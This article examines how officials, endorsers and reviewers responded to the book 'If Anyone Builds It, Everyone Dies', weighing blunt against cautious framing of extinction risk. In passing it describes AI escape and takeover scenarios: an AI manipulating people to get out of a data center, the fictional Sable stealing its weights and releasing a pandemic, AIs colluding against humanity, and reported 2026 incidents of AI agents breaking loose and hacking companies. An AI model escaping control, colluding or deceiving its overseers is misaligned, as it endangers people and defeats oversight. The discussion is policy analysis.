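# How politicians and officials received "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

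## What does the book say, and why was its reception treated as a test?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. It was released in the United States on September 16, 2025. Yudkowsky is a founding researcher of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares, who previously worked at Microsoft and Google, is MIRI's president. Shortly after release, the book was number eight on the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list and number seven on the combined print and e-book list, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*.

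### The argument and the demand

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they build them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals the system will pursue. Developers correct unwanted behavior with more training and with written instructions, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect those methods to fail once a system is capable enough to disregard them. It would then follow its own goals, and few goals are best served by keeping people alive. Soares told the news site Semafor, in Albergotti's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), that "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution" to almost any problem. In their view, humanity would lose the resulting conflict, and an off switch would not prevent this, because the system could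 manipulate people into letting it out of even a sealed data center. They conclude, and say they mean it literally, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge remotely like today's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask governments for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. On their campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, they call on leaders to declare support for the treaty and start drafting it now. They think a national law would not be enough, because the work would continue in other countries until someone succeeded.

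The book's online resources include *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the authors offer as an illustration, noting that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Each country would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. A new international agency would verify compliance, and any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip in 2025, would have to be monitored. The book suggests a limit of about eight. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, the authors accept that private owners would lose something, and say they also want a ban on research. Under MIRI's current draft agreement, as described in its *Summary* (2026), governments would monitor any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations and prohibit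 any above 10²⁴. The authors advise governments against starting with smaller steps that would only keep a shutdown possible, because they doubt the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

Few requests to a legislature go further than this one. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that some readers might be turned off, but that someone had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds." Soares had a more definite hope. About two and a half months before publication, he wrote in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay on MIRI's website, that he saw a real chance politicians would be taking extinction seriously by the end of the year. He already counted the book's advance endorsements as evidence that plain speech works.

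### Blunt and cautious framing

Soares was taking a side in an older quarrel among people who fear superintelligence about how to talk to policymakers. Blunt framing means telling them outright that AI may cause human extinction and that its development must stop, while cautious framing means leading with modest rules and nearer or more familiar harms, such as bioterrorism or deepfakes. The two differ more in content than in tone. Soares grants that arrogance annoys people and can cause a backlash, but he objects when someone who believes superintelligence is the pressing danger tells an official only that terrorists might use AI to make a bioweapon.

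Soares, writing for both authors in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against caution. One is that caution comes across as dishonest. Someone who argues for an issue they privately consider secondary will make a case that is not quite coherent. Listeners will conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something, and in either case will not want the speaker as an ally.

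Soares also thinks caution is unnecessary. He describes a dinner where people worried about AI raised the prospect of AI-assisted terrorism with a sitting elected official. The official replied that he had a larger fear, that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence and wipe out humanity, possibly starting within three years. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed politician, and Soares chose it, but it does show that at least one group of advocates misjudged what their listener was ready to hear.

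Another reason is that rules that deal well with deepfakes, or even with bioterrorism, leave companies free to go on building superintelligence, so a campaign could win such rules and still fail at its original aim. There may also be too little time to lead officials gradually from easier topics to harder ones. That takes years, and the heads of AI companies were saying that AI could outperform human AI researchers within one to four years. Soares adds that he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics.

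The case for caution begins with credibility. Officials hear alarming predictions all the time and cannot investigate each one, so they learn to dismiss people who demand attention by citing enormous stakes. A book with this title invites that reaction. Stephen Marche, reviewing it for the *New York Times*, compared reading it to spending time with annoying college students on their first mushrooms. Albergotti read it with an open mind and was unconvinced, partly because he saw no way to disprove the thesis. An official who looked further would find that the book's position is far from the middle of expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Albergotti cites, nearly 3,000 AI experts gave a median answer of 5 percent for the chance that AI leads to extinction. An adviser whom officials have dismissed as a crank will have trouble getting them to consider even a smaller request.

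Being honest does not always mean being blunt, either. Many people who work on AI risk think disaster is much less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do. One of them, replying to Soares under the LessWrong post *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, put the risk nearer 25 percent than 90. The commenter could not candidly say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed stop might leave the world worse off, and drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah had to go but gave too little thought to what would follow.

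Modest bills also have a record of passing. In the month before he vetoed California's best-known AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen others on what he called specific, known risks. A narrow law still binds companies, and the order in which people hear about risks may also matter. Another participant in the same discussion suggested that people become readier to hear about extinction if they first hear about jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, which they can see for themselves.

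That last suggestion has been tried on a small scale. In the fuller comment thread on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an organizer who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, said they had started with this plan and abandoned it. The organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright drew little attention. The organizer could not explain why. These efforts were meant to recruit activists, though, and a legislator weighing a bill is in a different position.

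### California's SB 1047

Both camps cite SB 1047 in their favor, a bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of that compute threshold.

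The bill would have required developers, before training such a model, to write and follow a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. It would have banned a model's release if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm by a model acting with little human oversight. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could sue. Penalties for violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for repeat violations.

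Soares says the bill "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". That is too dismissive, because the bill also banned dangerous releases. He is more accurate about its framing. The bill's opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not extinction. Wiener defended it in the same terms, telling KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to commit these harms and that "it's not science fiction at all." Legislators had still encountered the warning about extinction. The analysis of *SB 1047* (2024) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies named human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI.

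The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32–1. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by actual risk, that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also worried about curtailing innovation, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

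Soares had advised the drafters, some of whom are his friends, to be far more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger regulation. They did not take the advice. One of those friends thought the veto proved the advice wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and a milder version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the incumbent technology companies. In Soares's view, these remarks showed that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to restrict an ordinary young industry. He thought the drafters had invited this mistake by asking for annual reports, an unlikely request from people who believed that everyone was about to die.

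Newsom's message gives little support to either reading. He objected to how the bill identified dangerous models, and a blunter preamble or milder duties would not have resolved that objection. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The remarks by Cruz and Vance, as Soares quotes them, are about regulation in general.

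In his MIRI essay, Soares concedes that the episode "didn't actually discriminate" between his friend's view and his own. An event favors one theory over another only to the extent that the first theory made it more likely, and these two views made the veto about equally likely. Someone who thinks bluntness works better on politicians expects a cautious bill to fail because it hides its purpose. Someone who thinks caution works better can expect this particular bill to fail because it was still not cautious enough. The veto therefore gives neither of them much reason to change their mind. A comparison with a blunt bill before the same governor would have helped, but nobody ran one.

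The two sides also had partly different goals. A critic on LessWrong argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that he remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. People could agree on every fact about SB 1047 and still judge it differently, depending on whether they measured success by laws passed or by what politicians were willing to discuss.

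### What would tell the two views apart

The book's reception can be better evidence than the veto if it includes reactions that one view predicts and the other does not. Public statements by serving officials are more useful for this than private praise, which carries no risk for a politician and fits both views. If extreme claims damage credibility, officials who must face voters and colleagues should keep their distance from a book with this title. If Soares is right that many already share the fear and are waiting for someone to voice it, officials should begin to speak under their own names. Former officials risk less, so their statements are weaker evidence.

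An official's statement must be clear enough that both camps would interpret it the same way. Early in 2025, Cruz asked Elon Musk, somewhat dismissively, how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Soares thought the question was an encouraging sign, but some of his friends were discouraged by Cruz's dismissiveness.

A skeptic who moves toward the book's argument after reading it is much stronger evidence that bluntness works than a legislator who has worried about superintelligence for years and now recommends the book. The book gives that legislator something to point to, which helps the authors but shows little about whether it persuades people. Soares gives the example of the friend who helped draft SB 1047, who said that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their sense of what Washington would treat as respectable. The friend added that success in 2025 would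 not show that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

The strongest evidence would be action that matches the book's demand, starting with the public support for a treaty that the authors want from leaders. New reporting rules would fit the cautious view at least as well, even if their sponsors had praised the book. National bans fall in between. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence, which Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), comes much closer to the demand than Representative Brad Sherman's domestic bill, which MIRI welcomed while insisting on international coordination. A single legislator can introduce a bill, but passing it takes a majority, and the two views differ most on that step.

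AI kept improving, which weakens all of this evidence. Soares's critic on LessWrong argued that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely for that reason, in which case politicians would have grown more receptive whatever anyone said. Soares thinks the effect is real but smaller. He had found congressional staff receptive from the summer of 2023, and he dates the dinner with the elected official to late 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek's models changed the conversation. His account of those meetings is private, so nobody else can check it. A public statement or a bill is therefore better evidence about the effect of framing when the politician behind it cites the book, or an equally blunt briefing, as the reason.

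## Who endorsed the book before publication, and who declined?

The endorsements that encouraged Soares were blurbs, short recommendations used in a book's publicity. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, released the first batch in June 2025 in MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* added more in September. Many of the blurbs came from scientists, writers and actors, and seven came from former U.S. government officials and advisers. Ben Bernanke had run the central bank, and the other six had worked in national security, three of them at the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and defense policy.

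| Endorser | Former post | Position taken in the blurb |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal | Special assistant to the president for national security affairs; NSC senior director for arms control and nonproliferation | Finds the case for near-certain extinction compelling |
| Fiona Hill | NSC senior director | Praises the book as a plea to step back from self-annihilation |
| R.P. Eddy | NSC director | Treats the danger as real and asks for guardrails |
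| Ben Bernanke | Chairman of the Federal Reserve | Recommends the book |
| Emma Sky | Political adviser to the commanding general of U.S. forces in Iraq | Recommends the book as essential reading |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Under secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Calls the issue serious, without asking readers to agree |
| Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan | First director of the Defense Department's Joint AI Center | Doubts extinction but supports precautions |

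### From agreement to doubt

Wolfsthal came closest to accepting the book's conclusion. In the version of his statement that Bourgon released, he called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation" and asked governments to act together. His full statement, which Yudkowsky and Soares print on their page of praise, is slightly more guarded. He wrote that *if* artificial general intelligence leads to annihilation, its imagined benefits mean nothing, and he gave his opinion of the book's case in an aside. He ended by warning that companies' incentives to keep building will prevail unless governments recognize the risks and act together.

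Wolfsthal advised the Obama administration on nuclear security and now directs work on global risk at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank. FAS (2024) reports that it received $1.5 million in September 2024 to study how AI affects nuclear deterrence, bioengineering and other global risks. The money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also endorsed the book. FAS was already working on AI risk when Wolfsthal read the manuscript, though nothing about the grant suggests that he wrote something he did not believe.

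Eddy had known Yudkowsky's argument for even longer. He worked on counterterrorism and served at the NSC under President Clinton. In 2017 he and Richard Clarke, another White House veteran, published *Warnings*, a book about experts whose predictions of disaster went unheeded. They interviewed Yudkowsky for it, and in an article for the news site GeekWire they asked whether he was "a modern-day Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) found their portrait of his concerns fairly good. Eddy's blurb for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which tells people to read the book and "demand the guardrails", shows that he was willing to speak in public, but it is poor evidence that the book changed his mind, because he already knew the argument.

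Hill and Bernanke wrote less about their own beliefs. Hill attributed the prediction to the authors' "chilling analysis", though her closing words about the brink of self-annihilation suggest that she shared much of their alarm. Bernanke's two-sentence endorsement praised the book's account of the risks that advanced AI "could pose" and ended with "Recommended." Sky mostly summarized the argument before urging people to read the book.

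Spaulding, who ran what is now the government's main cybersecurity agency, wrote that the issue "merits — really demands — our attention." She added that readers did not have to agree with the book's prediction or its prescriptions. Yudkowsky and Soares omit that second sentence from their shorter publicity page, and Soares omits it again where he lists the blurbs as a promising sign for speaking bluntly. The cut makes Spaulding look like a firmer supporter than she was, though publishers often trim blurbs.

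Shanahan, a retired three-star Air Force general, wrote that he was skeptical that current AI development would lead to extinction, but allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. Bourgon reported that several people he knew in Washington were surprised to see a blurb from him. Yet Shanahan was the only one of the seven to praise the book's proposals, which he thought deserved serious consideration as "global guardrails and risk mitigation". None of the seven mentioned a treaty or a ban, the book's central demand.

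### The refusals

Soares described the refusals in his MIRI essay. He and his colleagues sent unsolicited emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Many media personalities said they did not endorse books but invited the authors onto their shows. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, so the list of endorsers includes few of the professionals best placed to judge the technical argument.

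Personal connections worked much better. Soares could not remember anyone who had turned the book down after an approach through a friend of a friend, though he thought there were probably a few. Bernanke came to it this way. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* had a childhood friend whose father is a prominent economist, and the friend liked an advance copy enough to recommend it to Bernanke. Soares's team tried to keep a table of all its attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall response rate.

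Most elected officials declined as well, some after praising the book in private. Soares wrote in the summer of 2025 that none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately would yet endorse it publicly. Many of the officials and staff Bourgon had spoken to in recent weeks, in both Congress and the executive branch, also would not comment publicly, often despite private praise. He concluded that there was "a long way to go" before enough policymakers felt ready to discuss the issue openly.

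Someone who favors caution would have predicted roughly this, but the officials may have had other reasons for staying silent. Federal ethics rules generally bar executive-branch employees from using their titles to endorse a product, so some of these officials would have had to decline to endorse any book. Their private praise may also have been mere politeness, and Soares himself reported it "for whatever that's worth".

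Some of those who stayed silent did not fully agree with the book. Someone involved in its campaign wrote in the LessWrong discussion that some readers who already had views on AI risk found the book compelling but not wholly convincing, and did not want to say so publicly. Shanahan was in much the same position but was willing to publish his doubts.

A blurb is also a fairly low-risk way to take a position. Another participant, borrowing an argument from the blogger Scott Alexander, said that praising an author is a safe way to voice a taboo view, because the speaker can leave it unclear how much of the view they hold and let the author argue for it. If that is right, the authors asked members of Congress for something less risky than a speech about extinction, and still did not get it.

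### Five out of seven

Soares put the most weight on the responses from national security professionals. He thought his side had approached only seven of them. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time, which Soares admitted might have been a polite way of saying they weren't interested. He had expected a much weaker result.

Five out of seven is 71 percent, but seven people is a very small sample. A Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a rate from a small sample, gives a 95 percent range of about 36 to 92 percent for the share of all such professionals who would praise the book. That range assumes MIRI picked the seven at random, which it did not, and no formula can correct for the way they were chosen.

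"Strong praise" also doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Soares presumably counted Spaulding's blurb among the five, since it was already public when he wrote and he called only Shanahan's statement qualified. If so, at most four of the seven, or 57 percent, publicly accepted the book's conclusion.

The count was also out of date by September. The book then had seven endorsers from national security, one more than Soares had counted, including Hill, Sky and Brooke Taylor, who heads a company called Defending Our Country. Either the person who had lacked time found it, or the team approached more people. If it did approach more, the authors have not published how many of them declined.

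### Are people ready to hear it?

Soares called the responses "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready to hear about AI danger from those who speak bluntly. Readers on LessWrong mainly challenged how he had collected the evidence.

One critic argued that endorsements mean something only if the book goes to skeptics, because otherwise its promoters send it to many well-known people and print whatever praise comes back. Someone replied that an employer still learns something from a job applicant's references, even though the applicant chose them. The critic conceded that blurbs are some evidence but thought they were weaker evidence than references. An applicant has only a few possible references, all of whom have seen the applicant's work, while a publicist can keep asking strangers until enough of them agree, and most of those strangers can't judge whether the book is right.

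A MIRI insider answered that the team had sent out few copies and, apart from known allies such as Tegmark, had mostly chosen people whose endorsement would help rather than people likely to enjoy the book. The insider had expected Bernanke, Shanahan and Spaulding to disagree strongly and refuse, had expected Eddy to agree, and did not know Wolfsthal well enough to guess. That makes the selection less tilted toward sympathetic readers than the critic feared. But the insider admitted that some people who never replied may have read the book and disliked it.

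Shanahan and the security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed the book without being converted by it. A participant in the *New Endorsements* thread noted that Shanahan "definitely counts as a skeptic", and he was still one after reading the book. Schneier's endorsement surprised a longtime reader of his blog, who would have described him as scornful of fears that AI could cause extinction. Schneier had written that both skeptics and believers needed to understand the arguments. Both men took a blunt book seriously when they could have ignored it, which counts against the fear that any talk of extinction makes an author look like a crank.

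One reader of the MIRI essay found its argument only moderately convincing, because a lot of work had probably gone into getting strong quotations rather than a representative sample. Someone on the book's side told a different commenter that the endorsements would have been surprising "even if they had been maximally cherry-picked", because such quotations usually don't exist. In the earlier discussion of the blurbs, a LessWrong commenter had described watching people in AI safety seek such endorsements for many projects over the years and fail. The commenter thought the blurbs were extremely weak evidence of whether the book was correct, but that they did reflect a change in what respectable people would publicly endorse.

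Those earlier failures are the closest thing to a control group, but the comparison is rough because the earlier projects also differed from this book in subject, timing and their authors' fame, not only in bluntness. A proper test would have sent a blunt book and a cautious one to similar people in the same month. Without such a test, the blurbs show that bluntness did not prevent prominent endorsements, but they do not show whether it helped to win them.

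Another critic doubted part of Soares's explanation for why advocates sound timid in front of officials, which was that they are used to arguing among themselves over whether the risk is nearer 25 or 90 percent. The critic knew nobody who held back for that reason, and thought the people behind SB 1047 were quite willing to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced so few constraints. The critic took Soares's stories as evidence of which beliefs officials find persuasive, but not of how to express them. Soares replied that most people held back in the meetings he had attended, and that onlookers were openly surprised when someone spoke bluntly and it went well. He found even the word "risks" timid, and wrote that a passenger in a car hurtling toward a cliff should shout "STOP", not propose a talk about "gravity risks". He allowed that he and the critic might have seen different conversations.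 The blurbs cannot settle this disagreement, because they record reactions to one blunt book, not how other advocates usually talk.

The endorsements surprised an SB 1047 drafter, a friend whom Soares had been asking which ones would impress people in Washington. This was the most useful reaction, because an opponent's surprise is better evidence than an author's satisfaction.

A co-author of an AI policy report written mostly in 2023 supported the friend's caveat that success in 2025 is weak evidence about 2023. This person recalled heavy resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI", and thought that pushing harder at the time would have backfired. By mid-2025, the co-author said, entire government offices took the prospect seriously. The co-author gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that forecast superintelligence within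 the decade. If that is right, officials had begun to change their minds well before anyone sent them this book.

The participant whose friend had reached Bernanke guessed instead that the book would have collected roughly the same blurbs in 2021, and perhaps even in 2016, simply because it persuades general readers. Both views could be right, because a retired central banker can recommend whatever he likes in any year, but colleagues and officials have to approve the wording of a policy report.

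## How did policy commentators respond once the book was out?

MIRI chose who saw the book before it was published on September 16, 2025. After that, anyone could buy it and criticize it in print, so the reviews and interviews that followed are less tilted toward praise than the blurbs. However, editors and hosts still chose which books to discuss.

### The media tour

Coverage began a few days before the book's release. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a *New York Times* profile, Kevin Roose called Yudkowsky Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher. He wrote that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing Roose. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, the blogger thezvi judged the profile fair and mostly accurate. The *Times* also ran Stephen Marche's scathing review of the book.

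News programs mostly let the authors explain their argument. ABC News quoted only them in Good Morning America's *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (2025). Soares there compared humanity against a superintelligence to a high school football team against professionals, where nobody could predict the plays but everyone would know the winner. In October the CNN host Michael Smerconish interviewed him for *Nate Soares* (2025), an episode of Book Club with Michael Smerconish, and they discussed why people might not be able to simply unplug a dangerous AI.

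Several of the other hosts had political audiences. MIRI reported that Soares had appeared on *War Room*, the show of Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who, like Senator Bernie Sanders, opposes data centers. A year later, Yudkowsky and Soares listed Bannon among the people who had praised the book. At Politics and Prose, a Washington bookshop, Soares talked with Jon Wolfsthal, who had already endorsed it. Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, hosts a podcast meant to help policymakers. The notice for American Compass's *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?* presents him as a skeptic debating both authors.

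Soares had found before publication that hosts could invite him without endorsing his views. An invitation mainly shows that a host expects the guest to interest an audience. In September 2026 the news outlet Zeteo published an essay by Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, and announced that it would publish a reply the next day by Paris Marx, a technology critic who doubts the warnings about extinction.

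Soares's appearance on *The New Yorker*'s Washington Roundtable in May 2026 is a somewhat better sign of his standing. Staff writers Susan B. Glasser, Jane Mayer and Evan Osnos host the magazine's *The Political Scene* on Fridays. In *Is Washington Up to the Challenge of A.I.?* (2026), the panel discussed the public backlash against AI, the influence of venture capitalists, and the White House's sudden reversal that week on an executive order about AI safety. Eight months after the launch, political journalists wanted Soares's opinion on the week's policy news as well as on his book, though that doesn't mean they believed its conclusion.

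### What the Carnegie Endowment asked

Jon Bateman questioned Soares more closely about policy in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025). Bateman co-directs the technology and international affairs program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and Soares was his first guest on its relaunched podcast.

Bateman first asked why governments could not use surveillance and force against an escaped AI, as they do against drug cartels and terrorist groups. Soares thought governments might recover from some early escapes, but not once the AI was capable enough. He also doubted that people would take the precautions they imagine. Ten years earlier, he said, people had assured him that nobody would let an AI onto the internet and that only trained gatekeepers would talk to it. Companies then put their systems online as soon as they could.

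Bateman also told Soares that the field seemed to accept only about half of his case. He said many respected researchers agree that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, perhaps soon, but only a minority think alignment is so hopeless that research must stop. Soares replied that many of the others think a halt is impossible and don't really favor going ahead. If a bridge had a 25 percent chance of collapsing, he said, the city would close it, whatever the benefits of keeping it open.

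Many of the harder questions were about the treaty. Soares admitted that neither the United States nor China had much interest in one, which he attributed to officials not having noticed the problem. Bateman worried that a freeze would leave the United States permanently ahead, China slightly behind and everyone else at the bottom. Soares answered that other countries could still have chatbots and self-driving cars, and that the United States could let them use its chips remotely. Those countries would then have access to AI but no AI industry of their own.

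Bateman said that discussions he had taken part in about limiting cyber operations very often got stuck on monitoring and enforcement. He noted that the book accepts war as a last resort against a country that insists on building superintelligence, and asked what would happen if that country had nuclear weapons. Soares answered that the first line of defense was for every government to see that restraint is in its own interest. Next would come the treaty's own enforcement, and then nonviolent sabotage such as Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear program. If all of this failed, he said, countries should be willing to use force, and should say so clearly in advance to make war less likely.

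Bateman pointed out that Stuxnet had only delayed Iran's nuclear program, and that the United States and Israel later attacked Iran anyway. This is a serious problem for the book's remedy, because a nuclear-armed state could retaliate in ways that Iran could not.

Albergotti had doubted that a halt was possible, arguing that humanity has never stopped innovating in the face of grave risks. Soares gave Bateman a counterexample. Governments banned chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer began to heal. But industry could switch to substitutes for those chemicals, an option that doesn't exist for superintelligence.

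Bateman ended by calling the book remarkable and urging people to read it. But he said that persuading even a thoughtful person was "a tall bar", and that he hoped Soares was wrong. The bluntness did not seem to put him off. He found it odd to talk about the end of the world, but said that people in foreign policy already do so when they work on nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats.

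### Three unsettled questions

Jakub Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* for Lawfare, a site about national security law and policy. He had previously written a weekly newsletter at the Center for AI Policy. He thought the prose was persuasive but the central thesis unproven, because it depends on unsettled questions about how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

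Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity cannot solve alignment with anything like its present knowledge. They compare the problem to three kinds of engineering. A space probe's defects often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for every gap, and in alignment the attacker could be the AI itself.

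Kraus objected that analogies can mislead, especially about a technology with no precedent. The book compares AI training to evolution, which shaped people to survive and reproduce but left them craving ice cream. Kraus answered that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to run tests, or made changes.

Kraus's main reason for optimism was that AI could help with alignment research. The authors reply that an AI able to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus accepted that today's chatbots are unreliable, but found it hard to rule out a system clever enough to help and safe enough to use. Neither side can prove its case, but the authors need the stronger claim, since they say that everyone will die and Kraus says only that people might survive.

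The authors think a misaligned AI would defeat humanity as a modern army would defeat a cavalry regiment from 1825. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes, and use science that nobody else understands. In a story that takes up three of the book's chapters, an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), starts a pandemic, and eventually takes over the world.

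Kraus replied that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could make a takeover harder at each step of the story. Companies could secure the weights, laboratories could tighten their controls, and cheaper AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes. He granted that an AI might greatly speed up research, but said that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories could still be difficult, particularly for a system only moderately smarter than people. He added that other AIs might resist one that tried to seize power. The authors expect those AIs to collude against humanity, because nobody would know how to align them either, so whether a takeover would succeed depends partly on whether people can align AI.

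The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agreed with the authors on this point. The reviewer, a parent, compared plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds' plans for a cookie raid. The reviewer argued that even a perfect plan would fail if nobody followed it, and noted that the United States could not even stop sales of its valuable chips to China.

Kraus thought the book sometimes assumes that society will reach superintelligence without reacting to the dangers along the way. In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks. Kraus expected job losses, scams or bioterrorism to alarm the public long before AI became that capable, which could lead to regulation. The authors answer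 in their online material that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus said would take another book to assess.

The events of 2026 gave each side some support. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that Anthropic announced a project in April to prevent a cybersecurity crisis, and that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and hacked other companies in July. Unlike in the Sable story, the public learned that AI was responsible. But OpenAI did not come forward until the end of July, and it became clear only in August how serious the incident was.

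Kraus also hoped that each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. The authors object that a method tested on an AI too weak to kill anyone may fail on one that can, just as tests on Earth may not show whether a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus could not see why they expected such a sharp difference between the two, and guessed that they had in mind the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Soares made the same comparison in his exchange with Bateman, but admitted that nobody knows where the threshold for AI is, or whether it exists. This weakens the book's claim to certainty more than its warning, and Kraus himself wrote that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

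### Argument, remedy or tone?

Kraus objected to the book's argument, specifically to how sure the authors are of it. That objection would also apply to a gentler book with the same reasoning. Only an objection to tone bears directly on whether blunt framing works, and few of the reviews by people who follow policy relied on one.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who opposes strict AI regulation, also rejected the argument. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Chilson (2026) wrote that the book's extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, but that the book offers a string of thought experiments. The demand is fair, though direct evidence of extinction would arrive too late to be useful. Evidence about individual steps in the argument is possible. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller,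 who had criticized both the argument and the prose, partly changed his mind about whether AIs come to want things, but not about the prose. In one experiment, models gave a positive judgment about 74 percent of the time, but only 3 percent when told that such judgments would bring "punishment". Miller called this a gesture toward having a goal.

Matthew Yglesias, who writes about politics and policy, recommended the book in a post that thezvi reprinted. He agreed that building a true superintelligence with current knowledge would be profoundly dangerous, but he did not believe that one was imminent or that the odds of survival were zero, and he found the proposed solutions unpersuasive. He still credited the authors for not shying away from "a conclusion that's become unfashionable".

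The reviewer for The Argument agreed with about half the book but thought it relied on two premises that the authors barely defend: that nobody can build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals, and that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. If the first is wrong, companies might simply build a much better ChatGPT. The reviewer also doubted that the world would give up the wealth expected from AI without proof that superintelligence was both near and uncontrollable.

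The same review compares the quarrel over blunt framing to the one between progressive and centrist Democrats. The centrists think extreme views put people off, and want to study AI further before asking for more. Yudkowsky answers that someone who thinks a plane has an even chance of crashing should ground it first and test it afterward. He also thinks a ban would be more popular than voluntary audits, because Americans already dislike AI. The reviewer does not know who is right about public opinion, but suggests that a presidential candidate in 2028 could say, "No company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs." The line is blunt, but voters could accept it without believing that everyone will certainly die.

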